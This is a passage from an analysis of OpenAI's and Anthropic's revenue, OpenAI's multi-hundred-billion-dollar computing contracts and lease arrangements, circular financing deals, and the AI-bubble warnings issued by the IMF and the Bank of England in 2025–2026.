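The evidence for Anthropic's 2025 revenue mix is less direct than for its total revenue. An investment memo by Galileo Research (2026) put API use at 70 to 75 percent of revenue and businesses at about 80 percent. PitchBook (2026) also estimated the business share at 80 percent. Sacra reports that the prospectus shows a similar mix for the first nine months of 2026, with 79 percent of revenue from customers who paid by use and 21 percent from subscribers. On the estimates above, OpenAI's API and custom work brought in between 10 and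 28 percent of its 2025 revenue.

Anthropic also grew faster than OpenAI. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.38 billion for the third quarter. That leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. Anthropic's revenue nearly tripled from the first half to the second, while OpenAI's doubled. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to about $9 billion over the year, though OpenAI's grew by more in dollars.

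The mix helps explain the difference in growth rates, since API bills rise with use while subscription fees are fixed. Tully reports that Anthropic had 950 customers worth more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later. Rijo puts its net revenue retention at the later date at about 900 percent, compared with PitchBook's earlier guess of 140 to 170 percent. A rate of 900 percent means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as before, an increase a Plus subscriber could match only by upgrading to the $200 plan.

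Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year. By the two companies' own accounting, it did in the second quarter of 2026.

It is harder to say which mix is more stable. OpenAI's consumer revenue came from tens of millions of people, so losing any one of them made almost no difference. But subscribers could cancel in any month. If 5 percent did so each month, OpenAI would lose 46 percent of them within a year and would have to replace them to keep its revenue level.

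Anthropic's later accounts weaken one reason PitchBook gave for rating the company's revenue highly in June 2026, which was that contracts bind business customers, while consumers stay out of habit. At the end of September 2026, customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet recognized, according to Sacra, less than the $17 billion it had recognized in the previous three months. Most of its customers' spending therefore also depended on habit, and five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

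Businesses also watch what they spend. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Price cuts can also reduce Anthropic's revenue from customers who stay. It estimated that they cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI's API business faced the same problem, but its subscriptions did not.

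## 2025: computing contracts and the "light" balance sheet

In 2025, OpenAI recognized $13.07 billion in revenue and contracted to buy roughly $610 billion of computing capacity from four cloud companies, about 47 times that revenue. It also announced three agreements with chipmakers, which it measured in gigawatts, and a venture called Stargate that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers. OpenAI could sign cloud contracts this large because its partners would raise the money and own most of the machines, an approach Friar called "keeping the balance sheet light".

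### The commitments of 2025

| Date | Partner | Size | Term | Form | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Stargate, with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | $500 billion, 10 GW | four years | stated intention to invest | became a label for several partners' sites |
| March to September | CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | five years for the first contract | three purchase contracts | — |
| July | Oracle | more than $300 billion, up to 4.5 GW | about five years | purchase contract | — |
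| September | Nvidia | at least 10 GW; up to $100 billion for OpenAI | in stages from late 2026 | letter of intent | the companies dropped it in February 2026 |
| October | AMD | 6 GW | several years from late 2026 | binding agreement, price unpublished | — |
| October | Broadcom | 10 GW | late 2026 to end of 2029 | term sheet | — |
| October | Microsoft | $250 billion | unpublished | purchase contract | the companies amended their wider agreement in April 2026 |
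| November | Amazon | $38 billion | seven years | purchase contract | OpenAI added $100 billion in February 2026 |

Adding up the whole table would count some capacity twice. Oracle's new sites belong to Stargate, for example, and many of them will run on Nvidia's chips.

Stargate began as a separate company. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as its first shareholders and said the company "intends to invest" $500 billion, a nonbinding plan. By September the name covered most of OpenAI's American data center projects, regardless of who paid for them. OpenAI (2025) then counted nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, including sites that Oracle and SoftBank were developing and its work with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

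The contracts with cloud companies are firmer. OpenAI says it "contracted to purchase" $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing business. OpenAI (2025) described the Amazon deal as a $38 billion commitment, with all the initial capacity due by the end of 2026. CoreWeave (2025) listed three contracts, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion, and Newsio (2025) says the first runs for five years. OpenAI described the Oracle deal more vaguely, as "a partnership that exceeds $300 billion", but Oracle has since referred to it as a contract.

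Of the three chip deals, only AMD's was a "definitive agreement", as OpenAI (2025) put it. OpenAI committed to 6 GW of AMD's chips and can buy them directly or through cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In return, AMD gave it a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million in total for about a tenth of AMD, but it earns the shares in stages, much like a rebate, as its purchases grow and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

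OpenAI (2025) reported that it had signed a term sheet with Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI make chips of its own design. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract and usually doesn't oblige either side to complete it.

The Nvidia deal was similarly loose. Under a letter of intent, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems, OpenAI (2025) announced. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the two companies still had no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. They never completed one, and they abandoned the plan for a simpler $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

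### How the balance sheet stays light

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given date. If OpenAI borrowed money to build a data center, the building and chips would appear as assets and the loan as a debt. OpenAI would have to repay the loan on schedule even if the building opened late or stood empty.

Under Friar's method, OpenAI instead signs a contract to use capacity that a partner doesn't yet have. The partner raises money, partly on the strength of that contract, and buys the chips and builds or leases a site. As each part of the site comes into service, OpenAI starts paying for it, and the partner uses those payments to cover its running costs and repay its lenders. The chips and the debt stay on the partner's balance sheet, and OpenAI records its payments as an operating expense.

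At a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle itself leases the data center from the developer Crusoe, Data Center Dynamics reported. OpenAI's payments there have to support both companies and their lenders.

Stargate's plan to spend $500 billion on 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt, gives an idea of how much money this keeps off OpenAI's books. At that price, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $95 billion to build, more than seven times its revenue for the year.

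### Flexible contracts and payment in tranches

The 2025 announcements include a few examples of OpenAI's flexible contracts, though Friar gave none. OpenAI can run its models on Nvidia's chips at Amazon, on AMD's chips and eventually on chips of its own. If one design is late or performs poorly, OpenAI can place its next order elsewhere. This protects it better against a bad supplier than against weak demand, because it must still pay what it has already promised.

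The words "up to" may offer more protection. CoreWeave's contract values and Oracle's 4.5 GW are both maximums, and none of the companies has published the minimum. Outsiders also know little about OpenAI's rights to cancel. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), from the small investor-news site AIStockWire, tallies signed contracts using suppliers' filings and company announcements. It found that OpenAI could partly cancel its contracts with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras, which total $42.4 billion. It found no published cancellation terms for the other $688 billion.

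Friar also wrote that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals". A tranche is a portion of money that a company releases only after a condition is met. If OpenAI thought it might need 4 GW, it could order 1 GW now and the next only if customers were using, say, 80 percent of the first. If demand then stalled, it would have at most 1 GW too much. But land, power connections and chips take years to secure, so a partner would either charge for holding the other 3 GW or offer it to someone else.

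The tranches that OpenAI and its partners have described in public don't quite match Friar's claim. Nvidia was to pay $10 billion on signing and the rest as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*. That money depended on installing machines, which OpenAI could do whether or not customers wanted them. AMD's warrant does depend partly on commercial milestones, which the companies haven't disclosed. Both sets of tranches also control what OpenAI receives from a supplier, whereas Friar was describing what OpenAI commits. Her claim may well be true of contracts that no outsider has read. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she repeated that milestones help determine when projects advance, again without naming any.

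She claimed that this approach avoids "locking in more of the future than the market has earned". The contracts are worth 47 times a year's revenue, and whether they meet that standard depends almost entirely on their minimums and exit terms, which are unpublished.

### What OpenAI still owes

Renting computing capacity keeps a loan off OpenAI's balance sheet, but a promise to pay for that capacity can be as binding as a loan. Under American accounting rules, a loan appears as a liability as soon as the borrower receives the money. A promise to buy services in future years generally doesn't, because the supplier hasn't delivered anything yet. A long lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet when the lease starts, and a computing contract may count as a lease if it gives the customer control of particular machines.

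Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how strict such contracts can be. AIStockWire's tally includes $441.7 billion of Anthropic contracts that it can't cancel, among them minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic has to pay those minimums even if it leaves the machines idle, though it can end any of the three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI has made no such filing, and its terms may or may not be as strict.

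OpenAI does have one advantage over a borrower. If a partner delivers capacity late, OpenAI presumably owes nothing for it in the meantime.

OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year over five years. That is 4.6 times the revenue OpenAI recognized in 2025 and 2.8 times its annualized revenue at the end of that year.

The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported half that figure, $30 billion a year for the same 4.5 GW, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 GW would cost $225 billion to build. Over five years, Oracle would collect $300 billion at the higher rate but only $150 billion at the lower one, less than the cost of construction, so the higher rate fits a five-year contract better. The Journal's figure may describe an early year, before all the sites are running.

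The payments will almost certainly be uneven, since OpenAI pays as capacity arrives. If they rose in equal steps, the five bills would be $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion. OpenAI could just about pay the first from the roughly $35 billion in revenue it expected to recognize in 2026, if it spent little on anything else. The last would take more than a third of the $280 billion in revenue it was forecasting for 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). OpenAI could therefore afford the contract if its revenue grows about twentyfold in five years, but it also has other suppliers to pay.

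Most of the bill was still to come in late 2026. In November, Oracle said the Abilene site was nearly complete and that it expected to hand over racks of Nvidia chips at the next large site, in Shackelford County, Texas, within weeks (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

### If demand falls short

If the Oracle sites were all running and OpenAI owed $60 billion a year, but its customers needed only half the capacity, the result would depend on whether OpenAI could keep paying.

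| Party | OpenAI keeps paying | OpenAI stops paying half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | spends $30 billion a year on machines its customers don't need | loses the capacity and has to renegotiate or face Oracle's claims |
| Oracle | receives its full income | loses $30 billion a year but still owes its lenders and landlords |
| Oracle's lenders | receive their payments | depend on Oracle's other businesses |
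| Site owners such as Crusoe | receive rent from Oracle | receive rent as long as Oracle can pay |
| Chip suppliers | have already sold these chips but get fewer new orders | may also lose money if they gave Oracle credit |

In the middle column, OpenAI bears the loss. It could use the spare machines to train new models, which would reduce the waste but bring in no revenue that year. It might also rent them out, if its contract allows.

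In the right-hand column, the loss spreads to companies that never dealt with ChatGPT's customers. The size of Oracle's loss depends on why OpenAI's demand fell. If customers had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more machines and could take over some of Oracle's, but if companies had cut their AI spending generally, Oracle would have trouble finding another customer. Few companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic could use several gigawatts of capacity. Those two account for about 89 percent of the signed contracts in AIStockWire's tally, and Microsoft, in third place, has less than a tenth of OpenAI's total.

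Demand can also fall after a contract ends, and then the partner bears the loss from the start. In 2026 Microsoft stopped using computing capacity it had rented from Oracle and declined to renew the contract, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). A tenant that leaves at the end of its term owes nothing more. Oracle keeps the building, which should last for decades, and chips that are already several years old. OpenAI could do the same as Microsoft around 2030, and renting protects it from this risk more completely than from any other.

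### Renting or owning

The best argument for renting is that OpenAI could not have afforded to buy this much capacity. It burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*, and building 1 GW would have cost six times that. Lenders would also have charged a loss-making company more than they charge Microsoft.

Renting was also faster. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips to Abilene in June 2025, five months after the Stargate announcement, and OpenAI could start using Amazon's machines as soon as it signed the contract. If Friar was right that more capacity would have brought in customers faster, a year's delay would have cost OpenAI a lot of revenue.

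Renting also makes it easier to change chips, whereas a company that had already spent $50 billion per gigawatt on one kind could not easily switch to another. When OpenAI expanded its Amazon contract in February 2026, it committed to use about 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, as part of $100 billion in spending over eight years (OpenAI, 2026). That averages at most $6.25 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with about $13.3 billion under the Oracle contract if $300 billion buys the full 4.5 GW. The comparison is rough, because capacity arrives gradually under both contracts and a gigawatt of Trainium may do less work than a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips.

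The price includes the partner's profit. The payments to Oracle exceed the estimated construction cost by $75 billion. Some of that has to cover electricity, staff and interest, which OpenAI would also pay if it owned the sites, and we can't tell how much is left for Oracle. But Oracle also keeps the sites when the contract ends. Where Oracle leases from another company, as at Abilene, that company has to make a profit too.

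OpenAI also depends on its partners' ability to borrow. In October 2025 it was talking about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, far more than Microsoft would have wanted on its own balance sheet, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). This is partly why OpenAI had to recruit so many other partners, some with less money than Microsoft.

In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion by selling bonds and shares, and then announced that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract. Part of that funding was vendor financing, meaning credit from its own suppliers. Oracle added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, Dina reported. It did not expect positive free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in May 2028. It expected more than $30 billion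 in fiscal 2029.

Oracle's statement, if accurate, settles whether Oracle can afford to build, but not whether OpenAI can afford to pay. In its forecast for 2029, Oracle presumably assumes that OpenAI can.

### How the plan changed in 2026

OpenAI's total spending plan fell sharply in February 2026 and then rose again.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | infrastructure commitments, over an unspecified number of years |
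| February 2026 | about $600 billion | compute spending by 2030 |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | signed contracts at face value, in AIStockWire's tally |

OpenAI did not have to cancel any of its big cloud contracts to reach the February figure, though it was less than half the earlier $1.4 trillion. Its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave came to about $610 billion at the end of 2025, almost exactly the new total, and some of that falls due after 2030. The $1.4 trillion covered a longer or at least vaguer period, and it probably included gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI had only said it intended to build. Investors worried even about the smaller number. By April there were questions about whether OpenAI's revenue could keep up with it, according to *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’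 says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026).

The July figure comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculated that it is 43 percent higher than February's, though part of the difference may come from counting infrastructure as well as compute. The July figure averages $171 billion a year. OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn had fallen slightly, which Stan attributed to partners financing much of the construction. A higher revenue forecast would also reduce cash burn, and OpenAI had raised its forecast for 2030 from $280 billion to $350 billion.

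AIStockWire's $730 billion total is useful because we can largely rebuild it from the companies' announcements. Oracle's $300 billion, Microsoft's $250 billion and Amazon's $138 billion add up to $688 billion, the amount with no published cancellation terms. CoreWeave adds $22.4 billion, which leaves $20 billion for Cerebras. The total evidently excludes the AMD and Broadcom deals, since neither has a published price. OpenAI's actual obligations could be higher than $730 billion because of those deals, or lower if spending falls short of the "up to" amounts.

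The contracts changed less than the totals did. The largest addition was the Amazon expansion. Amazon agreed at the same time to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. This was one of several deals that critics called circular financing. In April OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company and to cap the share of revenue it pays Microsoft until 2030 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's announcement did not mention the $250 billion, which AIStockWire still counted in November.

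OpenAI took some steps toward owning more of its computing infrastructure. It was one of Stargate's first shareholders, and it planned to put the chips it designed with Broadcom in "OpenAI's facilities" as well as partners' data centers. It was also working with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, on custom-designed data centers. SiliconANGLE, citing The Information's sources, described the custom chips and data centers as ways to cut costs.

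By the middle of 2026, however, OpenAI was moving back toward renting. In June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described a planned lease as completing OpenAI's shift from building to renting. At the end of July, Friar wrote that OpenAI could "own, partner, or buy", depending on the case. In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). This was probably the same project as the lease reported in June.

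That campus alone would have more than five times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI will rent it on a long lease, which accounting rules treat more like debt than any other form of renting. As each part opens and its lease begins, OpenAI will probably have to record the future rent as a liability, making its balance sheet much heavier.

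## Late 2025 and 2026: the fear of an AI bubble

While OpenAI was signing its computing contracts, investors and regulators were asking whether AI had become a bubble. Strictly defined, a market is in a bubble when only implausible future earnings could justify its prices or the amount that companies are investing, though people use the word for almost anything expensive. A later fall in prices doesn't prove there was a bubble, since reasonable investments can also lose money.

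OpenAI's own valuation shows how to apply the definition. If the investors who valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026 wanted to earn 10 percent a year, it would have to be worth about $1.37 trillion after five years. If buyers then paid 25 times annual profit for its shares, it would need an annual profit of about $55 billion. That is about a fifth of the $280 billion in revenue OpenAI was forecasting for 2030, and some large software companies keep a larger share of their revenue as profit. If revenue reached only $100 billion, OpenAI would have to keep 55 percent of it as profit, which hardly any large company does. Whether $852 billion was a bubble price therefore depends mainly on how plausible the revenue forecast was. The required profit is actually somewhat higher, because OpenAI will sell new shares before then and spread its profit over more owners.

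A bubble can also form around a useful technology, as one did around the internet in the late 1990s. According to Fortune (2025), Altman set off a fall in technology shares in August 2025 when he used the word "bubble" in answering a reporter. Two months later Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, spoke of an "industrial bubble" but insisted that the spending on AI would prove worthwhile. The spending could be both a bubble and worthwhile, since society may benefit from data centers even if their investors lose money.

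### Why OpenAI was at the center

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) compared OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments with the $20 billion in revenue the company expected that year, a ratio of 70 to 1. The $20 billion was an annualized run rate, and the ratio to the revenue OpenAI recognized in 2025 was 107 to 1.

Microsoft or Google could cover the losses from a badly planned data center with profits from other businesses. OpenAI was losing money and had no other business, so it could pay its future bills only if sales grew enormously or investors kept adding money. Its partners had meanwhile borrowed money, expecting OpenAI to pay them. Fortune put their debt at $96 billion and noted that the sector increasingly depended on this one company. A year later OpenAI still accounted for nearly half of the signed computing contracts in AIStockWire's tally.

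### How circular financing works

Critics also objected that some of OpenAI's suppliers were giving it the money to buy their products. They called this circular financing. Amazon's deal of February 2026 is a clear example:

1. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first, and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met.
2. OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion more on Amazon's cloud over eight years. That averages $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's first payment would cover a little over 14 months of the average bill.
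3. As OpenAI pays for the machines, Amazon records the payments as revenue. Amazon's investment doesn't count as an expense, because it receives OpenAI shares in return.
4. Stock market investors see the additional sales, expect more of them, and are willing to pay more for Amazon's own shares.

Amazon's shares rose about 4 percent on the day in November 2025 when it announced its original $38 billion deal with OpenAI. The rise added roughly $100 billion to Amazon's market value, more than the contract itself was worth, though other news may have contributed.

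Vendor finance, in which a supplier finances its customers' purchases, is an old practice and usually a sound one. A manufacturer may lend a farmer the price of a tractor, and the farmer repays the loan from the harvest, so the money ultimately comes from people who buy the crop. But vendor finance disguises weak demand when the buyer can pay only with the supplier's money, or orders more than it would if it had to find the money elsewhere. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecom companies that used the loans to buy its equipment. Many of them failed, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

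OpenAI resembles the farmer in that more than 90 percent of its 2025 revenue came from customers other than SoftBank and Microsoft, and it had repeatedly run short of machines to serve them. But that revenue didn't cover its costs. The Amazon deal therefore looks like ordinary vendor finance for machines that ChatGPT's current users need, but more like a joint bet on machines that would have customers only if OpenAI's forecasts came true.

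In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to measure the practice by reviewing 14 such deals made since 2023, according to Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. AI companies had received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. The financing would cover about two-thirds of the promised purchases. Vamvakidis and Wu did not name the deals, and their $1.4 trillion total matches OpenAI's commitments of October 2025 only by coincidence.

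The IMF objects that a supplier that invests in its customer can lose several times over. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, an ordinary cloud company would lose some of its business, but Amazon would also lose part of its investment at the same time. Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the IMF called this "wrong-way risk". The companies receiving the investment owed about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them accounted for most of the financing and the promised revenue.

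### Friar's "backstop" remark

On November 5, 2025, two months before her post about the $20 billion, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She said a government could provide "the backstop", meaning a guarantee that would make the financing possible.

Under a government guarantee, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't. Lenders will then accept a lower interest rate and lend a larger part of the price. On a $40 billion loan for a data center, a rate one percentage point lower would save the borrower $400 million a year. The project's owners would keep any profit, even though the public would bear much of the loss if it failed.

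Friar corrected herself on LinkedIn the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" for its infrastructure commitments and that her use of the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that the United States needed to build industrial capacity, and that business and government should both play a part. On November 6 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of the industry.

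Altman replied on X that day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, and that if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail. He also predicted that OpenAI would end the year with a run rate above $20 billion, and put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Altman was already using the $20 billion figure to answer doubts about whether OpenAI could pay before Friar published it.

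The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI was in trouble, because cheaper loans would appeal to any company planning to build on this scale. But it showed how much the plan depended on borrowing costs, even if partners did most of the borrowing.

### Can OpenAI pay its bills?

The best-known estimate of OpenAI's funding gap came from the British bank HSBC in November 2025. Its analysts concluded that OpenAI would need $207 billion in new financing by 2030, even with annual revenue above $200 billion by then. Fortune (2025) reported that they put the cost of OpenAI's cloud and AI infrastructure at $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030.

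Accounts of the calculation differ on one important number. ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* describes $282 billion of cumulative cash flow as money that OpenAI would have available for its bills. According to Fortune, HSBC expected cumulative free cash flow to be negative. Fortune's version fits the arithmetic much better:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash shortfall to 2030 | $282 billion |
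| Cash reserve HSBC wanted OpenAI to hold | plus $10 billion |
| Sale of AMD shares | minus $26 billion |
| Debt OpenAI could still draw | minus $24 billion |
| Cash and similar funds already available | minus $17.5 billion |
| Remaining gap | about $225 billion |

HSBC also counted on new capital from Nvidia, which could explain most of the remaining $18 billion difference. If the $282 billion were money coming in after costs, OpenAI would have no gap.

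HSBC's shortfall of $282 billion over slightly more than five years averages about $54 billion a year, which doesn't look outlandish next to OpenAI's forecast cash burn of $45 billion for 2026. HSBC's infrastructure estimate also held up reasonably well, as OpenAI's July 2026 plan for about $856 billion by 2030 was only slightly higher.

The $207 billion gap is much less certain than it looks, because small changes in revenue growth can change it a lot. OpenAI's forecast of $280 billion in revenue for 2030 was up to $80 billion higher than HSBC's. If that difference built up evenly over five years, OpenAI would collect as much as $240 billion more than HSBC expected. That would close the gap if OpenAI could serve the extra customers without buying more capacity. If revenue instead fell short of HSBC's forecast by $240 billion, the gap would roughly double.

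HSBC's analysts also said they didn't know how far OpenAI could reduce its commitments if demand or money ran short, according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. They named ways to fill the $207 billion gap, including new investment, borrowing and higher revenue. OpenAI has already attracted new investment. Amazon's $50 billion alone would cover about a quarter of the gap, though most of that money is conditional.

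The funding gap is HSBC's estimate of how much OpenAI must raise, and young companies routinely raise money. OpenAI would become insolvent only if investors refused to fund it and it couldn't cut its spending quickly enough.

### What the Bank of England and the IMF warned about

The official warnings of 2025 were mostly about share prices. In October the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*). In December the Bank compared American share valuations with those before the dot-com crash and called AI companies' valuations "particularly stretched", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. But it also announced plans to lower the amount of capital that banks must hold, so it evidently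 thought British banks could survive a fall in technology shares.

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) likewise estimated, using valuation models, that risky assets were priced well above what expected profits and interest rates would support. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that valuations were approaching those of the internet boom 25 years earlier and that a sharp correction could slow growth, Axios reported in *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025).

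By late 2026 both institutions were paying much more attention to debt.

| Institution | Warning in 2025 | Newest warning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | October and December: stretched share prices could fall sharply | November 26: AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and could spread stress |
| IMF | October: asset prices are well above fundamentals | November 16: circular financing has passed $1 trillion, and a loss of confidence could hurt growth and financial stability |

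The Bank of England was concerned that the largest data center operators, known as hyperscalers, were borrowing heavily. It expected their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that much of the financing runs through separate companies set up for a single purpose, whose debts the hyperscalers may support with leases or guarantees. Investors who read only a hyperscaler's balance sheet can miss these commitments.

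The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), so the hyperscalers don't owe all of it to bondholders. Some of the guarantees may never cost them anything.

The IMF's tone changed during 2026. In April it wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability ["appears modest currently"]. By October it listed a fall in AI-related assets among the three main risks to markets. In November Georgieva said circular financing had reached just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, but was still relatively small. She described the world economy as "standing on one leg" because growth depended heavily on AI. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing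 Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026) reported that in the IMF's worst case, an AI disappointment would lower American share prices by 20 percent in 2026 and leave world output 1.1 percent below its expected path by 2028.

None of these official figures shows whether OpenAI can pay its bills. HSBC's estimate was about OpenAI's solvency, while the 2025 warnings were about shareholders and most of the 2026 warnings were about lenders. OpenAI, shareholders and lenders could get into financial trouble at different times. If ChatGPT's customers moved to Anthropic, OpenAI might fail while AI shares held up and Anthropic took over many of the data centers. If interest rates rose, AI shares might fall by a third while OpenAI met every payment. A lender could lose money on a badly located data center in an otherwise healthy market.

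The risks are still connected, mainly because OpenAI has to raise so much money. If share prices fell, investors would be less willing to buy OpenAI's shares at a high valuation, and suppliers whose shares had fallen would find it harder to invest. An analyst at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that $50 billion or more could leave the system if Nvidia pulled back from financing its customers, according to EconoTimes.

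### The replies

In October 2025 Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, told Axios that not all bubbles are financial and that she saw few signs of a financial one. Her distinction matters because shareholders can lose a great deal without bringing down banks, as long as they haven't bought their shares with borrowed money. Her argument was weaker by July 2026, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted a substantial increase in the use of borrowed money in stock markets.

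The markets have nevertheless coped so far. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that the damage to other markets was limited and that the British financial system had been resilient (*Financial Stability Report*, November 2026).

The most common reply to fears of a bubble is that customers are paying large and growing amounts for AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was higher than OpenAI's in all of 2025. This rules out the idea that the industry consists of suppliers passing the same money around. It is weaker evidence of OpenAI's solvency, because a company may sell a lot of something for less than it costs to provide, and OpenAI was still making large operating losses.

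Defenders of the spending also point to shortages of computing capacity, such as the one that had forced OpenAI to turn new subscribers away. Those shortages show demand for existing machines, but they don't show that customers would buy far more capacity at much higher prices, and OpenAI was planning roughly that kind of expansion. The Bank of England made a related point in July 2026, when it cited "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains" from AI (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*).

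The last major reply is that very profitable companies are paying for most of the investment. Many dot-com companies had little revenue and depended on outside money, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Google can fund AI with earnings from their other businesses. The IMF accepted part of this argument in October 2026, when it reported that the companies at the core of the AI industry had been profitable so far, which eased the pressure on their valuations, according to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

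However, profits cover less of the hyperscalers' spending than they did. The IMF found that their free cash flow was falling fast and that they were issuing 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. The Bank of England's figure was lower, at 8 percent, perhaps because it counted only AI-related bonds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Big-Ticket Tech Deals Need to Keep Pace with AI Boom* (2026) put technology companies' spending for the year at more than $730 billion. If that figure covers roughly the same companies, the $305 billion in bonds would pay for about two-fifths of the spending.

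*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) also described growing "fear and exasperation" among lenders in October. By November, according to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), the question was whether there was enough capital to finance everyone's plans. The Bank of England thought the demand for capital might already be pushing up interest rates worldwide. Higher rates would make new data centers more expensive to finance, including the ones OpenAI intends to rent.

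## January 2026: the argument that computing capacity drives revenue

OpenAI is renting so much capacity because it expects more computing power to bring in more revenue. Friar argued this in January 2026, writing that OpenAI's "ability to serve customers—as measured by revenue—directly tracks available compute". She also made a separate claim, that more compute between 2023 and 2025 "would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization".

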